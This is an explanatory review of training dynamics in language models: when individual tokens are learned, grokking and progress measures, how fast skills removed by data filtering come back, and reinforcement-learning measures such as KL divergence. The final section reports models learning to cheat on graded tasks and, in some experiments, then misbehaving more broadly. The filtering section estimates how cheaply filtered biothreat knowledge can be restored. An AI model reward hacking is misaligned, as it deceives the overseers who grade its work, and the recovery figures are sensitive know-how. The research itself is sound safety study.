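Δ is the size of the drop, and τ, the learning time, is when half the drop has happened. λ sets how steep the drop is, and the middle 80% of it takes 4.4/λ. For example, if a token's loss falls from 3 to 1, with τ at 40 billion tokens and λ at 0.44 per billion, the loss is still 2.8 after 35 billion tokens and 1.2 after 45 billion. The probability the model gives the token rises from 5% to 37% over the whole drop. In the real data the median drop was smaller, at 0.8 nats, which slightly more than doubles the probability.

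The drops had similar shapes but happened at widely different times. Many came early and fewer came later, roughly following a power law. This spread is enough to produce a smooth curve. If every drop is the same size and the share of tokens still to be learned falls as t^−0.3, the excess loss also falls as t^−0.3, so ten times as much training halves it.

The fitted sigmoids add up to the observed loss, as expected, since each was fitted to a piece of it. A better test was to replace every token's own drop with one average shape and keep only the learning times. The result still closely matched the speed at which the overall loss fell. The sigmoid is a simplification, because real loss histories are noisy and the model gets worse at predicting some tokens. In the 2022 study's example from the first *Harry Potter* book, the model became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" once induction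 heads formed, because every earlier "Mrs" was followed by "Dursley".

The model tended to learn tokens in books, papers and general web pages first, and tokens in reasoning problems and code last. It learned rare tokens later than common ones, and tokens that depend on distant context later than those predictable from the last few words. The team's example tokens improved at similar times in three runs with different seeds. This contrasts with the findings of Baherwani and colleagues, but it is weaker evidence because it comes from fewer runs and a few representative tokens.

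A model can learn an important skill without a visible change in its average loss. If the skill lowers the loss by 1 nat on one token in 10,000, the average falls by only 0.0001 nats. This is one reason the loss at which one skill appears is a poor guide to when another will appear.

Developers can also shift the learning times by changing the data. The team used a first run to find passages with many tokens that the model would learn between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then restarted from step 2,000 and showed the model more of those passages and fewer of the least useful ones. The loss on held-out text fell 11% faster than with the original mixture.

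## Sudden generalisation, and internal measures that move before it

A model's test score can stay low for thousands of steps and then quickly rise to nearly 100%, even though its weights have been changing steadily. A measure of that hidden change could track a model's progress towards a single skill before it can do the task. Researchers have found such measures, mostly in very small networks, but so far they are much more useful for explaining a jump afterwards than for forecasting one.

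### A network that learns to add on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. This means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Every step used all the training pairs, so one step was also one epoch.

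The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on unseen pairs. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

The usual measures of progress didn't signal the jump in advance. Training loss was already very low long before it, and the amount of distinct data hadn't changed because the network kept training on the same 3,830 or so pairs. Steps and compute rose at the same rate throughout.

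The team then worked out how the finished network adds:

1. It places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face with 113 hours, and stores the position as a sine and a cosine.
2. It combines the two positions with the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching one for sines. This gives the position of a + b.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct.

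Here w is 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle. A single circle would be unreliable, because the right answer would score 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 0.998. This network uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up their scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 2.6.

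To check this explanation, the team removed parts of the network's computation. The network did no better than chance when they removed the five key frequencies, but removing the other 95% of frequencies improved its performance slightly.

### Eight thousand epochs of hidden progress

Once they knew the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could go back to earlier checkpoints and measure how much each one relied on them. They used two measures:

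- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the network's output. It falls as the circular method starts to work.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are missing. Memorized answers are spread over all frequencies, so removing five hardly affects them. Excluded loss therefore rises as the network shifts from memory to the circular method.

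| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The network built its general method during the second phase, while its results on unseen pairs hardly changed. The memorized solution was still adding noise to the network's answers. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends this work to other mathematical operations, the jump comes when the general method becomes strong enough to compete with the memorized one.

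Weight decay drives the change, because the circular method needs smaller weights than memorization does. With less weight decay the jump came much later, and without regularization it never came. When the network had enough training pairs, the losses on seen and unseen pairs fell together, with no delay. The figure of 10,000 epochs is therefore specific to this setup.

### Hidden progress without memorization

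Grokking needs a fixed set of examples that the network can memorize. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) showed in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that a network can also acquire a skill suddenly when every example is new. Each example was a row of n random values, each +1 or −1, and the label was the product of the values at k fixed positions, which the network had to learn to identify.

The task is hard because a partly correct guess gives no feedback. If three of 50 values determine the label, there are 19,600 possible triples, and a guess with two of the three right predicts the label no better than chance. Yet networks of many designs solved small versions within 100,000 steps. In most designs, the error stayed flat for a long time and then fell quickly.

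The team's explanation is that the gradient is slightly larger for the values that matter, so every step strengthens the right weights a little. For one neuron with equal starting weights, the difference is on the order of n^(−(k−1)/2), where n is the number of values and k is the number that matter, and it takes roughly n^(k−1) examples to detect. With 50 values and three that matter, that is about 2,500 examples, ignoring constants. If the networks had instead been searching at random until they got lucky, some runs would have finished almost at once, but none did in a million trials.

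Barak and colleagues proved that this leads to a plateau in a simplified network. It splits the values into k equal groups, each containing one that matters, takes a weighted sum of each group, and multiplies the sums. All weights start at 1. If training is noise-free and moves in tiny steps, only the k relevant weights change, and each grows at a rate equal to its own size to the power k − 1. For k = 3 this gives

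relevant weight = 1 / (1 − t)

where t is training time, scaled so that the weight becomes infinite at t = 1. The table applies this to 3,000 values in three groups. The error rates come from treating the other 999 values in each group as noise.

| Training time | Relevant weight | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.0% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 49.2% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 44.7% |
| 0.98 | 50 | 15.2% |
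| 0.99 | 100 | 0.2% |

By t = 0.9 the relevant weights have grown tenfold, but the network is barely better than guessing. Under the theorem, when k is at least 3, the share of training spent above 49% error approaches 100% as the groups get larger.

In this idealized case, two early readings of an internal measure would be enough to predict when the jump will happen, because one divided by the relevant weight falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t = 1. This works only because we know the equation for the weight's growth, and nobody has such an equation for a skill in a language model.

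For ordinary networks, the team tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It grew during the plateau and behaved differently when the labels were pure noise. This measure doesn't require knowing in advance which values matter.

### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient also requires no knowledge of what the network is learning. It describes how freely the weights can change without making the loss much worse. If V is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε, leaving out a logarithmic factor,

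V ≈ constant × ε^λ

and λ is the coefficient. Suppose a model has two weights and the loss rises in every direction, like a bowl. Then λ is 1, and halving ε halves the area of acceptable settings. If the loss depends on only one of the weights, like a long groove, λ is 1/2 and halving ε removes only 29% of the area. A lower coefficient means that more of the weights' freedom is going unused, so researchers also read it as a sign of a simpler model.

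Researchers estimate the coefficient at a checkpoint by repeatedly nudging the weights at random while pulling them towards low loss and back towards their starting point. A smaller average rise in loss means a lower coefficient.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the coefficient through the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters. They used flat spots in the coefficient's curve to divide training into five stages, then looked for matching changes in the model.

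| Steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | Common short phrases, and how to use a token's position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Attention to the previous token, the first part of the induction circuit |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads |
| After 17,000 | Nothing the team could identify |

It is impressive that a measure with no information about language revealed these stages, and similar ones appeared with other random seeds. But the coefficient changed at the same time as the behaviour, not before it. The method also works best in hindsight, since one can't be sure a curve has a flat spot until it starts moving again. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), a later study of how such a model develops, still lists the main changes in the fifth stage as undetermined.

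During the second stage, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began passing information to each other before Hoogland and colleagues could measure any related change in attention or output. But they knew which heads to examine because they had already seen which ones eventually formed the circuit.

### A collapse in dimension before hard skills

The most direct attempt to find an early warning in language models is *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026). It uses RankMe, a measure of how many dimensions a model's internal activity effectively occupies. For each task, one records the activity of the last layer on a set of examples, finds the strength of each independent direction in it (the singular values), and divides these by their total to get shares p. Then

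RankMe = exp(−sum of p × ln p)

Two directions of equal strength give 2, while a split of 90% to 10% gives 1.4.

Billa trained models of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight simple tasks such as copying, sorting and multiplication. For every task, RankMe fell sharply in the first 200 to 1,000 steps and later recovered. For modular arithmetic it fell to about 2 at every model size, which fits the finding that a circle is enough for that task. Billa counted a skill as acquired once accuracy stayed at 50% or more for three checkpoints in a row. On the three hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication), RankMe reached its low point before the model acquired the skill in all 54 combinations of task, model size and seed.

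This result is weaker than it sounds, because the collapse happens early for every task and hard tasks take thousands of steps to learn. Almost anything in the first 1,000 steps will come before the model learns them. How far ahead the collapse comes mostly reflects how long the task takes to learn. The second-smallest model learned the medium level of addition at step 3,100 and the hardest level of multiplication at step 54,000.

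The same collapse and recovery occurred in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. RankMe ranked seven sets of test prompts in nearly the same order in the smallest and largest of these models, with a correlation above 0.92 at 71 of 72 checkpoints. A small model can therefore show roughly how RankMe will behave in a model 17.5 times its size, but not when the larger model will gain a skill. The order may be stable partly because every model was given the same prompts, which were much more varied in some sets than in others.

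None of the seven sets gave an early warning. Billa suggests this is because the tasks are easy for the models, which learn them during the collapse itself. To find a hard task, Billa screened seven more and chose one on logical deduction, in which the model works out the order of several items from clues. The 2.8-billion-parameter model scored 0% up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000, the end of training. RankMe had reached its low point at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000.

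Billa reports a lead of about 49,000 steps, or 103 billion tokens. That matches the gap between the recovery and step 50,000, when the model still got three quarters of the questions wrong. Under the 50% rule used for the small models, the lead would be about 142,000 steps.

The 410-million-parameter model is a bigger problem for the idea. Its RankMe on the same task also reached a low point at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000, but its accuracy peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%. The same signal came before one success and one failure, so on this evidence RankMe doesn't show whether a skill is coming. Billa concludes that it can show this, though not when the skill will arrive.

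### What a probe can reveal about timing

Researchers can also train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the right answer from the model's internal activity. If the probe succeeds earlier in training than the model does, the information was present before the model could produce the answer.

In *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, Lam-Muir (2026) tried this on a 30-million-parameter model that passes its internal state through the same four layers several times before answering. The questions were about an invented world of entities and relations. A three-hop question starts from one entity and follows three relations to reach the answer, one of 40 entities. One version of the model learned from symbols and another from English-like sentences.

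After mastering two-hop questions, the symbolic version needed 70 epochs to master three-hop questions, while the verbal version needed 13,055. The verbal version then mastered four-hop questions in only 8 more. During the 13,055 epochs, it never got more than 3 of 40 four-hop test questions right, and it got none right at the end. We can't tell from test scores whether it was building a general method for following relations all that time or learned the fourth hop quickly for some other reason.

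The probe found some information about the answer early, but not much. On questions the verbal model couldn't yet answer, it picked the right answer 5.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% for chance and 4.8% for using only the frequency of each answer. For the symbolic version, the probe reached 10.2%, compared with 4.6% for the same probe on an untrained model. A probe can also read information that the model never uses, and Lam-Muir argues that only experiments that alter the internal state could show what the model relies on.

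Lam-Muir concluded that running the probe at successive checkpoints couldn't validly show when the information appeared, because a question left the sample as soon as the model got it right. Suppose the probe reads half the questions with 20% accuracy and the other half with 4%, for an average of 12%. Later these figures rise to 30% and 6%, but the model has now learned the first half, so only the second remains in the sample. The measured accuracy falls from 12% to 6%, although the probe has improved on both halves. A fixed set of questions would avoid this, but no set covering all 40 answers stayed unlearned across even two successive checkpoints.

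### Using internal measures as clocks

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. They can't use restricted loss to anticipate a skill's first appearance, because nobody can calculate it until a network has learned the skill and someone has worked out how the network performs it. It might help with a second run, if the new network learned the same method. But Nanda and colleagues say they can't predict when the jump will come, even with their measures.

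The measures are also hard to reuse on other tasks, because the circular frequencies are specific to modular addition. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) applies the same idea to a task whose right answers form a checkerboard, and has to redefine the rule-following part of the output using that pattern.

More general measures tend to give less warning. According to *ILDR* (2026), which proposes a new way to detect grokking early, the overall size of the weights usually changes at or after the jump, and measures based on the singular values of the weights give little lead time. In the modular addition network, the size of the weights started falling early but fell sharply only during cleanup. However, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports that in earlier work on modular arithmetic, a measure of curvature began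 rising 600 to 1,600 steps before the network generalized.

A warning signal also must not appear when no jump is coming. A network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy may be about to generalize or may never do so. Lead times measured only on runs that did generalize can't show whether a signal distinguishes these cases. This is harder with language models because even runs that differ only in their random seed can learn some skills at very different times.

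For now, internal measures are more useful alongside other measures of progress than as replacements for them. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) recommends plotting several together, including steps, training and test loss, the size of the weights, and the strength of the circuit. If the training score rises first, then the internal structure builds up, and the test score rises last, that sequence is much stronger evidence of hidden progress than a jump in accuracy alone. The length of the delay depends on whether researchers date the skill from 95% or 99% accuracy. Zhao advises saving checkpoints throughout training, not only the final one, which also lets researchers apply measures they think of later.

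## Withheld skills: a delay measured in loss

Developers sometimes remove text from a model's training data to keep it from learning something dangerous. In 2025 Anthropic reported training models without documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful. At one model size, the score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. Scores on ordinary tests didn't drop significantly.

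A filter like this may only postpone a skill, because a model can learn part of it from the rest of the text. In chess experiments that withheld most of the training signal for one skill, the delay was nearly the same for models of very different sizes when measured in loss, but not when measured in tokens.

### Thinning the targets for one skill

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained models on records of human chess games, with one move per token. They withheld the skill of getting out of check. A player's king is under attack on about 7% of boards, and the rules then allow only moves that end the attack.

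Marosi and Antal left the games intact, so every reply to check stayed in the model's input, but for most of those replies the training program didn't compare the model's prediction with the actual move. They call this target thinning, and f is the fraction of the skill's targets that they kept. They measured the skill in held-out games as the probability a model gave to legal replies, divided by the sum of that probability and the probability it gave to moves that leave the king attacked.

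They measured training progress by background loss, the loss on held-out text at every position outside the thinned class. Total loss would have been misleading, because being bad at answering check itself raises a model's total loss. Two models with equal background loss predict everything else equally well, so any difference in how they answer check can be attributed to the missing targets.

Background loss predicts skill well when no targets are removed from training. Marosi and Antal fitted curves of skill against background loss to their smaller models, then checked them on 98 other runs and 21 skills. The typical error was about 3% in the odds of a correct prediction. Removing the same share of randomly chosen targets did not change when the skill appeared, so the delay comes from losing these particular targets.

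### The delay in nats and in tokens

Keeping only 10% of the in-check targets delayed the skill by 0.29 to 0.49 nats in models with 9.7 million to 3.0 billion parameters. For example, if a model trained on all the in-check targets reached a given skill level at a background loss of 2.2, one trained on 10% of them would reach it at about 1.8. A tenfold increase in model size changed the delay by at most 0.03 nats.

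Those figures are for skill levels between 70% and 80%. At 66%, the delay grew by 0.04 to 0.06 nats per tenfold increase in size. Marosi and Antal left that level out because even fully trained models stay near it for a while, which makes it hard to tell when they cross it.

The delay grows slowly as more targets are removed. A curve fitted to the chess runs gives a delay of 0.14 nats for removing half of them, 0.37 nats for 90% and 0.48 nats for 97%.

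When the same runs are plotted against tokens, they separate by model size, because models of different sizes need very different amounts of text for the same fall in background loss. Among models trained with no in-check targets, one with 9.7 million parameters had a background loss of 2.21 after 77 million tokens and 1.83 after 619 million, eight times as many. One with 64 million parameters had a loss of 2.21 after 97 million tokens and 1.88 after 193 million, twice as many. A delay of about a third of a nat can therefore mean twice the training for one model and several times that for another. Some models may never reach 75%, and 35 of the 85 thinned chess runs ended before they did.

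A developer can measure the delay in small models and add it to a large model's curve of skill against loss. Marosi and Antal tried this on web text in which they made examples of certain skills rarer, such as closing brackets and making verbs agree with their subjects. Delays measured in models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters predicted those in 7-billion-parameter models with an average error of 0.058 nats.

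Thinning is a cleaner intervention than the filters developers use, which delete whole documents. Removing chess games that contained a check caused 78–87% as much delay as thinning to the same share. The delay from filtering whole subjects varied a lot. In a 1-billion-parameter model, cutting a subject's documents to 3% of their usual share delayed Chinese by 0.29 nats, astronomy by 0.62 and the programming language Rust by 0.97.

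### Effective supervision

Marosi and Antal derived a formula for how much skill a thinned model loses. It uses odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. They assume that a prediction combines what the skill's own targets teach, with weight f, and what everything else in the training data teaches. The second contribution is the corpus support, τ, measured in units of what the full set of targets would add. Then, at equal background loss,

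odds with a fraction f of the targets = odds with all of them × (f + τ) / (1 + τ)

The last factor is the effective supervision, which is τ / (1 + τ) for a model that kept none of the targets. The value of τ was found by comparing that model with one that kept all of them.

At a background loss of 2.75, τ was about 0.15. Keeping 10% of the targets then gives 0.25 / 1.15, or 0.22. If a fully trained model gives legal replies a 90% share, its odds are 9. Multiplying by 0.22 gives the thinned model odds of about 2, or a 66% share. The table applies the formula to the measured values of τ.

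| Background loss | τ | Share of full odds, 10% of targets kept | Share of full odds, none kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.75 | 0.15 | 22% | 13% |
| 2.35 | 0.076 | 16% | 7% |
| 1.95 | 0.027 | 12% | 2.6% |
| 1.85 | 0.0145 | 11% | 1.4% |

The gap widens as training continues, although the model without the targets also improves. As the loss fell from 2.8 to 1.85 nats, that model's overall odds of a legal reply rose 1.5-fold, while those of the fully trained model rose fivefold.

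The formula did well on chess without any fitted parameters. Its typical error was 0.039 logits for 9.7-million-parameter models and 0.089 for 64-million-parameter ones. (A logit is one unit of the natural logarithm of the odds, so an error of 0.039 logits changes the odds by about 4%.) Leaving out τ raised the errors to 0.92 and 1.59. But the smaller errors come from using one average τ for all positions. With a separate τ for each position, as in the derivation, the errors were 0.20 and 0.32. The formula therefore describes the average better than it describes individual positions.

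The formula was less accurate in the other domains Marosi and Antal tried, which were the board game Othello, strings of nested brackets, web text and SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as text. The errors were 0.26 to 0.80 logits for five skills in these domains and 1.7 logits for a bracket skill. Fitting two parameters at each background loss cut the errors to between 0.10 and 0.42 logits, but a formula fitted that way describes the delay without predicting it from first principles.

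### What it costs to learn the skill later

A filter is less useful if someone can easily add the skill afterwards. Marosi and Antal took models trained with none of the targets, restored the targets at different points in training, and counted the tokens needed for the skill to reach a fixed level. They expressed this count as a share of the tokens that a model of the same size needs from scratch.

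The extra training needed for the withheld skills fell steeply as the models improved. For a 9.7-million-parameter chess model, it was 24% at a background loss of 2.21, 11% at 2.04 and 0.8% at 1.83. Starting from each run's lowest-loss checkpoint, it was at most 0.10–0.78%, excluding 50 preparatory steps that contained none of the restored targets. Including those steps raises the range to 3.1–7.5%.

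The best predictor of how many tokens a model needed to learn a withheld skill was how skilled it would have been if it had had the data all along. The surplus is the number of logits by which the skill of a fully trained model of the same size and background loss exceeds the required level. At zero surplus, learning the skill took 30% of the tokens needed from scratch in chess, 24% in web text and 38% in SMILES. Each logit of surplus cut the tokens needed about tenfold in chess and web text and fourfold in SMILES.

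Suppose the required level is 60% and a fully trained chess model would reach 80%. The odds are 1.5 and 4, so the two levels differ by 0.98 logits, and the penalty falls from 30% to a little over 2%.

When the targets were restored before the point of zero surplus, the model still didn't gain the skill until background loss reached about the level at which a fully trained model gains it. The median difference in loss was at most 0.04 nats. This is good evidence for background loss as a measure of training progress, since restoring the data early did not let the model gain the skill without the general progress.

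Tokens are a better unit than steps for measuring the delay itself. With a batch a quarter as large, the longer chess runs needed 1.1 to 1.65 times the tokens but 4.3 to 6.6 times the steps.

### The control rule

A partly trained model might learn any new rule quickly. To test this, Marosi and Antal made a second rule by shuffling the move labels once and applying the same shuffle to every in-check target, so a model had to learn a consistent but meaningless set of replies. Models trained from scratch needed the same number of tokens for both rules, to within 6%. Models trained from the partly trained checkpoints needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the shuffled rule as for the real one.

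Some of the reduction in tokens is still general, because prior training also helps the model learn a meaningless rule. At the last 9.7-million-parameter checkpoint, the shuffled rule needed about 13 times as many tokens as the real one, but only roughly 10% of the tokens needed from scratch.

### Capitals and Rust at 7 billion parameters

Marosi and Antal repeated the test on two 7-billion-parameter models trained on web text. The text included sentences naming countries' capitals, but the models received no training signal on the names. The table shows how much training the models needed to reach a 20% probability for the right capital once the names were restored as targets. Fully trained versions ended at 33% and 39%.

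| Tokens read before the return | Background loss | Cost, first run | Cost, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 billion | 3.34 | Not reached | Not reached |
| 1.52 billion | 3.22 | 15% | 22% |
| 2.15 billion | 3.12 | 11% | 12% |
| 3.36 billion | 3.00 | 1.8% | 1.1% |

Models given the withheld targets from two earlier checkpoints onward also failed to reach the level within the 592 million tokens allowed. Fully trained models reached it at 3.22 nats, so the number of tokens needed again fell once the models had passed that loss. A shuffled list that gave each country the wrong capital took 12 times as many tokens to learn as the true list when training started from the last checkpoint, but only 1.3 times as many when it started from scratch. The formula also predicted how far a model that kept 30% of the capital targets fell behind, with an error of 0.14 logits, less than half the difference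 between the two runs.

The Rust test used a realistic filter. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on only 3% of the usual Rust documents predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, against 76% for an unfiltered model at the same background loss. Once training included the documents again, the filtered model closed half of the gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy, and nine tenths with 13%. But counting the Rust text that the filter had let through, the model had trained on 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model when half the gap had closed.

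The filtered model was slower to recover at writing working code than at predicting terms. When the withheld documents returned to the training data, 18% of its answers to programming tasks compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. Three quarters of the gap in term accuracy had closed after 40 million tokens, but the compile rate was only 20% after 126 million. It reached 37% after 500 million, when the unfiltered model was at 41%. The amount of training needed to regain a skill therefore depends heavily on the test, though this comparison rests on a single pair of models.

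### Stronger filtering and cheap recovery in the same models

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering works better in larger models. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model needed about 30 times less compute to match the largest models' loss on medical text when whole documents had been removed, and 7,000 times less when individual medical tokens had been removed.

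The 7,000 figure is less certain. If the models were all trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size, and the largest model used only about 890 times as much compute as the smallest. The 7,000 therefore probably comes from extending the unfiltered curve below the smallest model.

But Marosi and Antal read the results as showing that fine-tuning on medical papers brought the filtered models back to the loss of the unfiltered models with less than 0.2% as many tokens as pretraining. That share fell as models grew.

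Both findings can hold because they measure different things. The first is the gap between a filtered model and an unfiltered one of the same size, which is wider for larger models because they reach a lower background loss, where τ is smaller. The second is the extra training needed once the data is available, which shrinks as background loss falls. The 9.7-million-parameter chess models show both trends. As background loss fell from about 2.3 to 1.8, the odds of the model with no targets fell from 7% to under 2% of the fully trained model's, while the tokens needed to add the skill fell from roughly a quarter of the from-scratch number to less than a hundredth.

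The falling share in the medical experiments is weaker evidence, because larger models also had longer pretraining. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used a similar set-up, with about 20 pretraining tokens per parameter. As model size increased from 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, pretraining grew ninefold, but the fine-tuning needed after document filtering fell only from 130,000 tokens to 100,000. After token filtering, it rose from 160,000 to 230,000, though the largest model had a stricter filter.

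The trend can reverse. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, all trained on the same number of tokens. Larger models needed a larger share of pretraining tokens for recovery.

These three studies count a model as recovered when it matches an unfiltered model of its own size, and that target gets harder to reach as models grow. Marosi and Antal used a fixed level, which is more relevant to someone worried about a particular dangerous ability. Models that had made more general progress needed less training to reach that level.

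Recovery was cheap either way. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that it took at most about $80 of computing for their largest model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports the hardest case for an attacker. Its 6.9-billion-parameter models, trained on data filtered to remove material on biological threats, still scored below an unfiltered model after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant papers. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing that filtering would cost under $100 if the attacker already has a suitable dataset. EleutherAI, the research group that published a summary of the work, claims only that filtering resists tampering, and doesn't expect it to withstand unlimited high-quality data. The protection therefore depends mostly on how hard suitable data is to get.

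Filtering a skill out of training lasts longer than removing it afterwards. When both started from the same level, chess models trained without the targets needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn the skill as models that had learned it and then lost it. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, token removal took 13 times as many tokens to undo as a leading unlearning method, which alters a finished model to suppress what it knows.

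### Why a low test score is a poor guide

Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, but scores that low indicate little about how far the models were from medical competence.

Marosi and Antal compared 207 runs in which the model's test score was near its minimum when the withheld data returned. They paired runs in the same domain and tested how well each measure predicted which run would learn the skill with less training. The test score predicted this correctly for 53% of pairs, barely better than chance, compared with 77% for background loss and 85% for the surplus. Calculating the surplus requires a comparison model trained on the withheld data, which a developer may not want to build for a dangerous skill. Background loss is nearly as accurate and doesn't require a comparison model.

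The chess models show that a model can have most of a skill and still score poorly. A 64-million-parameter model trained without in-check targets put 48% of its probability on moves that would have been fine if the king weren't in check. But its top choice among the legal replies matched the human's move 64% of the time, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% by chance. It could already judge which replies were good, and mainly lacked the rule that it had to respond to check. Training on one million tokens of restored targets, 0.9% of the from-scratch amount, moved a third of its probability away from moves that left the king in check, but hardly changed its ranking of the legal replies.

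Models trained on games without any checks ranked the human's reply first in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for fully trained models. So the model's success didn't come only from reading replies to check in the text.

A more extreme case comes from SMILES, in which a digit marks where a ring of atoms closes. A model trained without those digits as targets gave the right digit a probability of 0.04%. Two training steps after the targets returned, the probability was 36%.

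### How far the results extend

Most of these skills are narrow and easy to score, such as answering check in chess, closing a ring or naming a capital. Designing a pathogen would require combining many skills. The ability to write working Rust code recovered more slowly, which suggests that combinations of skills may take longer to regain than the individual skills.

The 7-billion-parameter models are also less advanced than their size implies. They were trained on fewer than 4 billion tokens, or about half a token per parameter, whereas a model of that size would normally get at least 20 per parameter. Their background loss of 3.0 corresponds to an early stage of training. The tests therefore show that the relations hold in a large network, but the tests did not include a highly capable one.

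Real filters also miss some of the data they are meant to remove. Chess models trained with 3% of the in-check targets left in later needed a quarter as much training to learn the skill as models trained with none. Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from a few supplied in a prompt. Filtering would then stop getting more effective as models grow.

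## Reward hacking and misaligned behaviour during reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and a grader scores them. Steps, tokens, compute and loss measure progress less well in this stage than in pretraining. This is also the stage in which models learn to cheat on their tasks. In some experiments, models that began cheating also began to behave badly in other situations, so researchers have reason to time changes in behaviour from when the cheating began instead of by the amount of training.

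### Training on the model's own answers

In each step, the model writes several answers to each prompt in a batch, and a grader scores them. The grader may run code against tests, compare a result with the known solution, or use a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. The training program then makes answers that score above the average for their prompt more likely and those that score below it less likely. If 4 of 16 answers to a prompt are right and each right answer earns one point, the average is 0.25, so right answers get a weight of +0.75 and wrong ones −0.25.

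When all the answers to a prompt get the same score, the model learns nothing from them. If a model solves a hard problem 1% of the time and 16 answers are sampled for each prompt, all 16 will be wrong 85% of the time. How much the model learns from a million tokens therefore depends on how able it already is.

The number of answers per training step also differs a lot between studies. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 8,192, while *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) mostly used 768.

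During reinforcement learning, the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens underestimates compute because the model has to write the text before learning from it. Writing a token takes about a third as many operations as learning from it, yet Khatri and colleagues used 64 of their 80 chips for writing. Chips are inefficient at producing text one token at a time, so chip-hours are a poor guide to the number of operations. Compute per step also changes with the length of the answers. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) also counts the compute used to judge answers.

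Pretraining loss is a useful measure of where a model starts reinforcement learning, even though reinforcement learning doesn't aim to lower it. According to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), models with a lower pretraining loss consistently scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning compute. The loss predicted those scores better than it predicted the scores before reinforcement learning.

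### Distance from the starting model

Researchers can also measure how far a model has moved since reinforcement learning began. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of ln(probability now / probability at the start)

The average is over answers the current model writes, and each probability is for a whole answer. KL starts at zero. If the model now always gives an answer it used to give one time in a thousand, KL is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

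Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used KL to study what happens when a model trains too long against an imperfect reward model. The reward model's score keeps rising, but at some point the answers get worse. Human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's judgements. They then trained language models against the smaller reward models and treated the large model's score as the true score.

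With d for the square root of KL, the true score followed

R = d × (α − β ln d)

Here α sets how fast the score rises and β how strongly over-optimization pulls it down. The slope is α − β ln d − β, which is zero when

d = exp(α/β − 1)

At this peak the true score is β × d. The gain falls back to zero at d = exp(α/β), where d is 2.7 times its value at the peak and the KL is 7.4 times its value there. The table uses made-up values, with α = 1.

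| β | d at the peak | KL at the peak | True score at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 |

In the experiments, the same α fitted reward models of every size, while β fell smoothly as size increased. The peak therefore comes at a higher KL for larger reward models, and small changes in β shift it a lot, so no single KL is the right stopping point for all of them.

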